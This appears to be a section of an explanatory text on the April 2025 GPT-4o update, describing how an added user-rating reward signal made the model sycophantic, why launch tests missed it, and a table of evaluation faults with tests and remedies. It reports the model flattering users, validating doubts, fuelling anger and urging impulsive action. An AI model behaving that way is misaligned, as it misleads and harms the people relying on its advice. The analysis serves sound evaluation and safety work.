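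### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

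OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse.

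A small change in weights can cause such a shift. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so the exact contribution of the ratings is unknown.

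Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. These tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they probably shared the bias of the new training signal. A bigger test of the same kind would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well. It later called that decision wrong.

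Several faults may have contributed. A user may enjoy agreement in the moment and regret it later. Someone who asks about a business plan sees only the flattering reply and may never learn what an honest one would have pointed out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but it would help less when they never discover that the advice was bad.

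OpenAI also decided to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. These changes seem more important because they don't rely on users' ratings being right.

### Faults, signs and remedies

Detecting any fault other than random error requires a test that uses a different source of answers, a different moment or a different view of what happened.

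| Fault | Visible sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeated questions get different answers, with no overall direction | Repeat a sample of questions | Collect more answers |
| Systematic bias | Ordinary answers differ from trusted ones in a consistent direction | Ask trusted experts about a sample of each kind of question, including rare kinds | Correct for the measured bias, or rely on experts for the affected questions |
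| Unseen consequences | Scores change when evaluators learn what the system did | Show some evaluators the complete record | Give evaluators more information, or model what they believe |
| Impulsive choices | People spend a long time on things they later call a waste of time | Ask the same people again after a delay | Optimise their considered judgements, and make it easy to reject an option |
| Changed preferences | New answers contradict old ones in a consistent direction | Repeat some old questions | Discard the answers that no longer apply |
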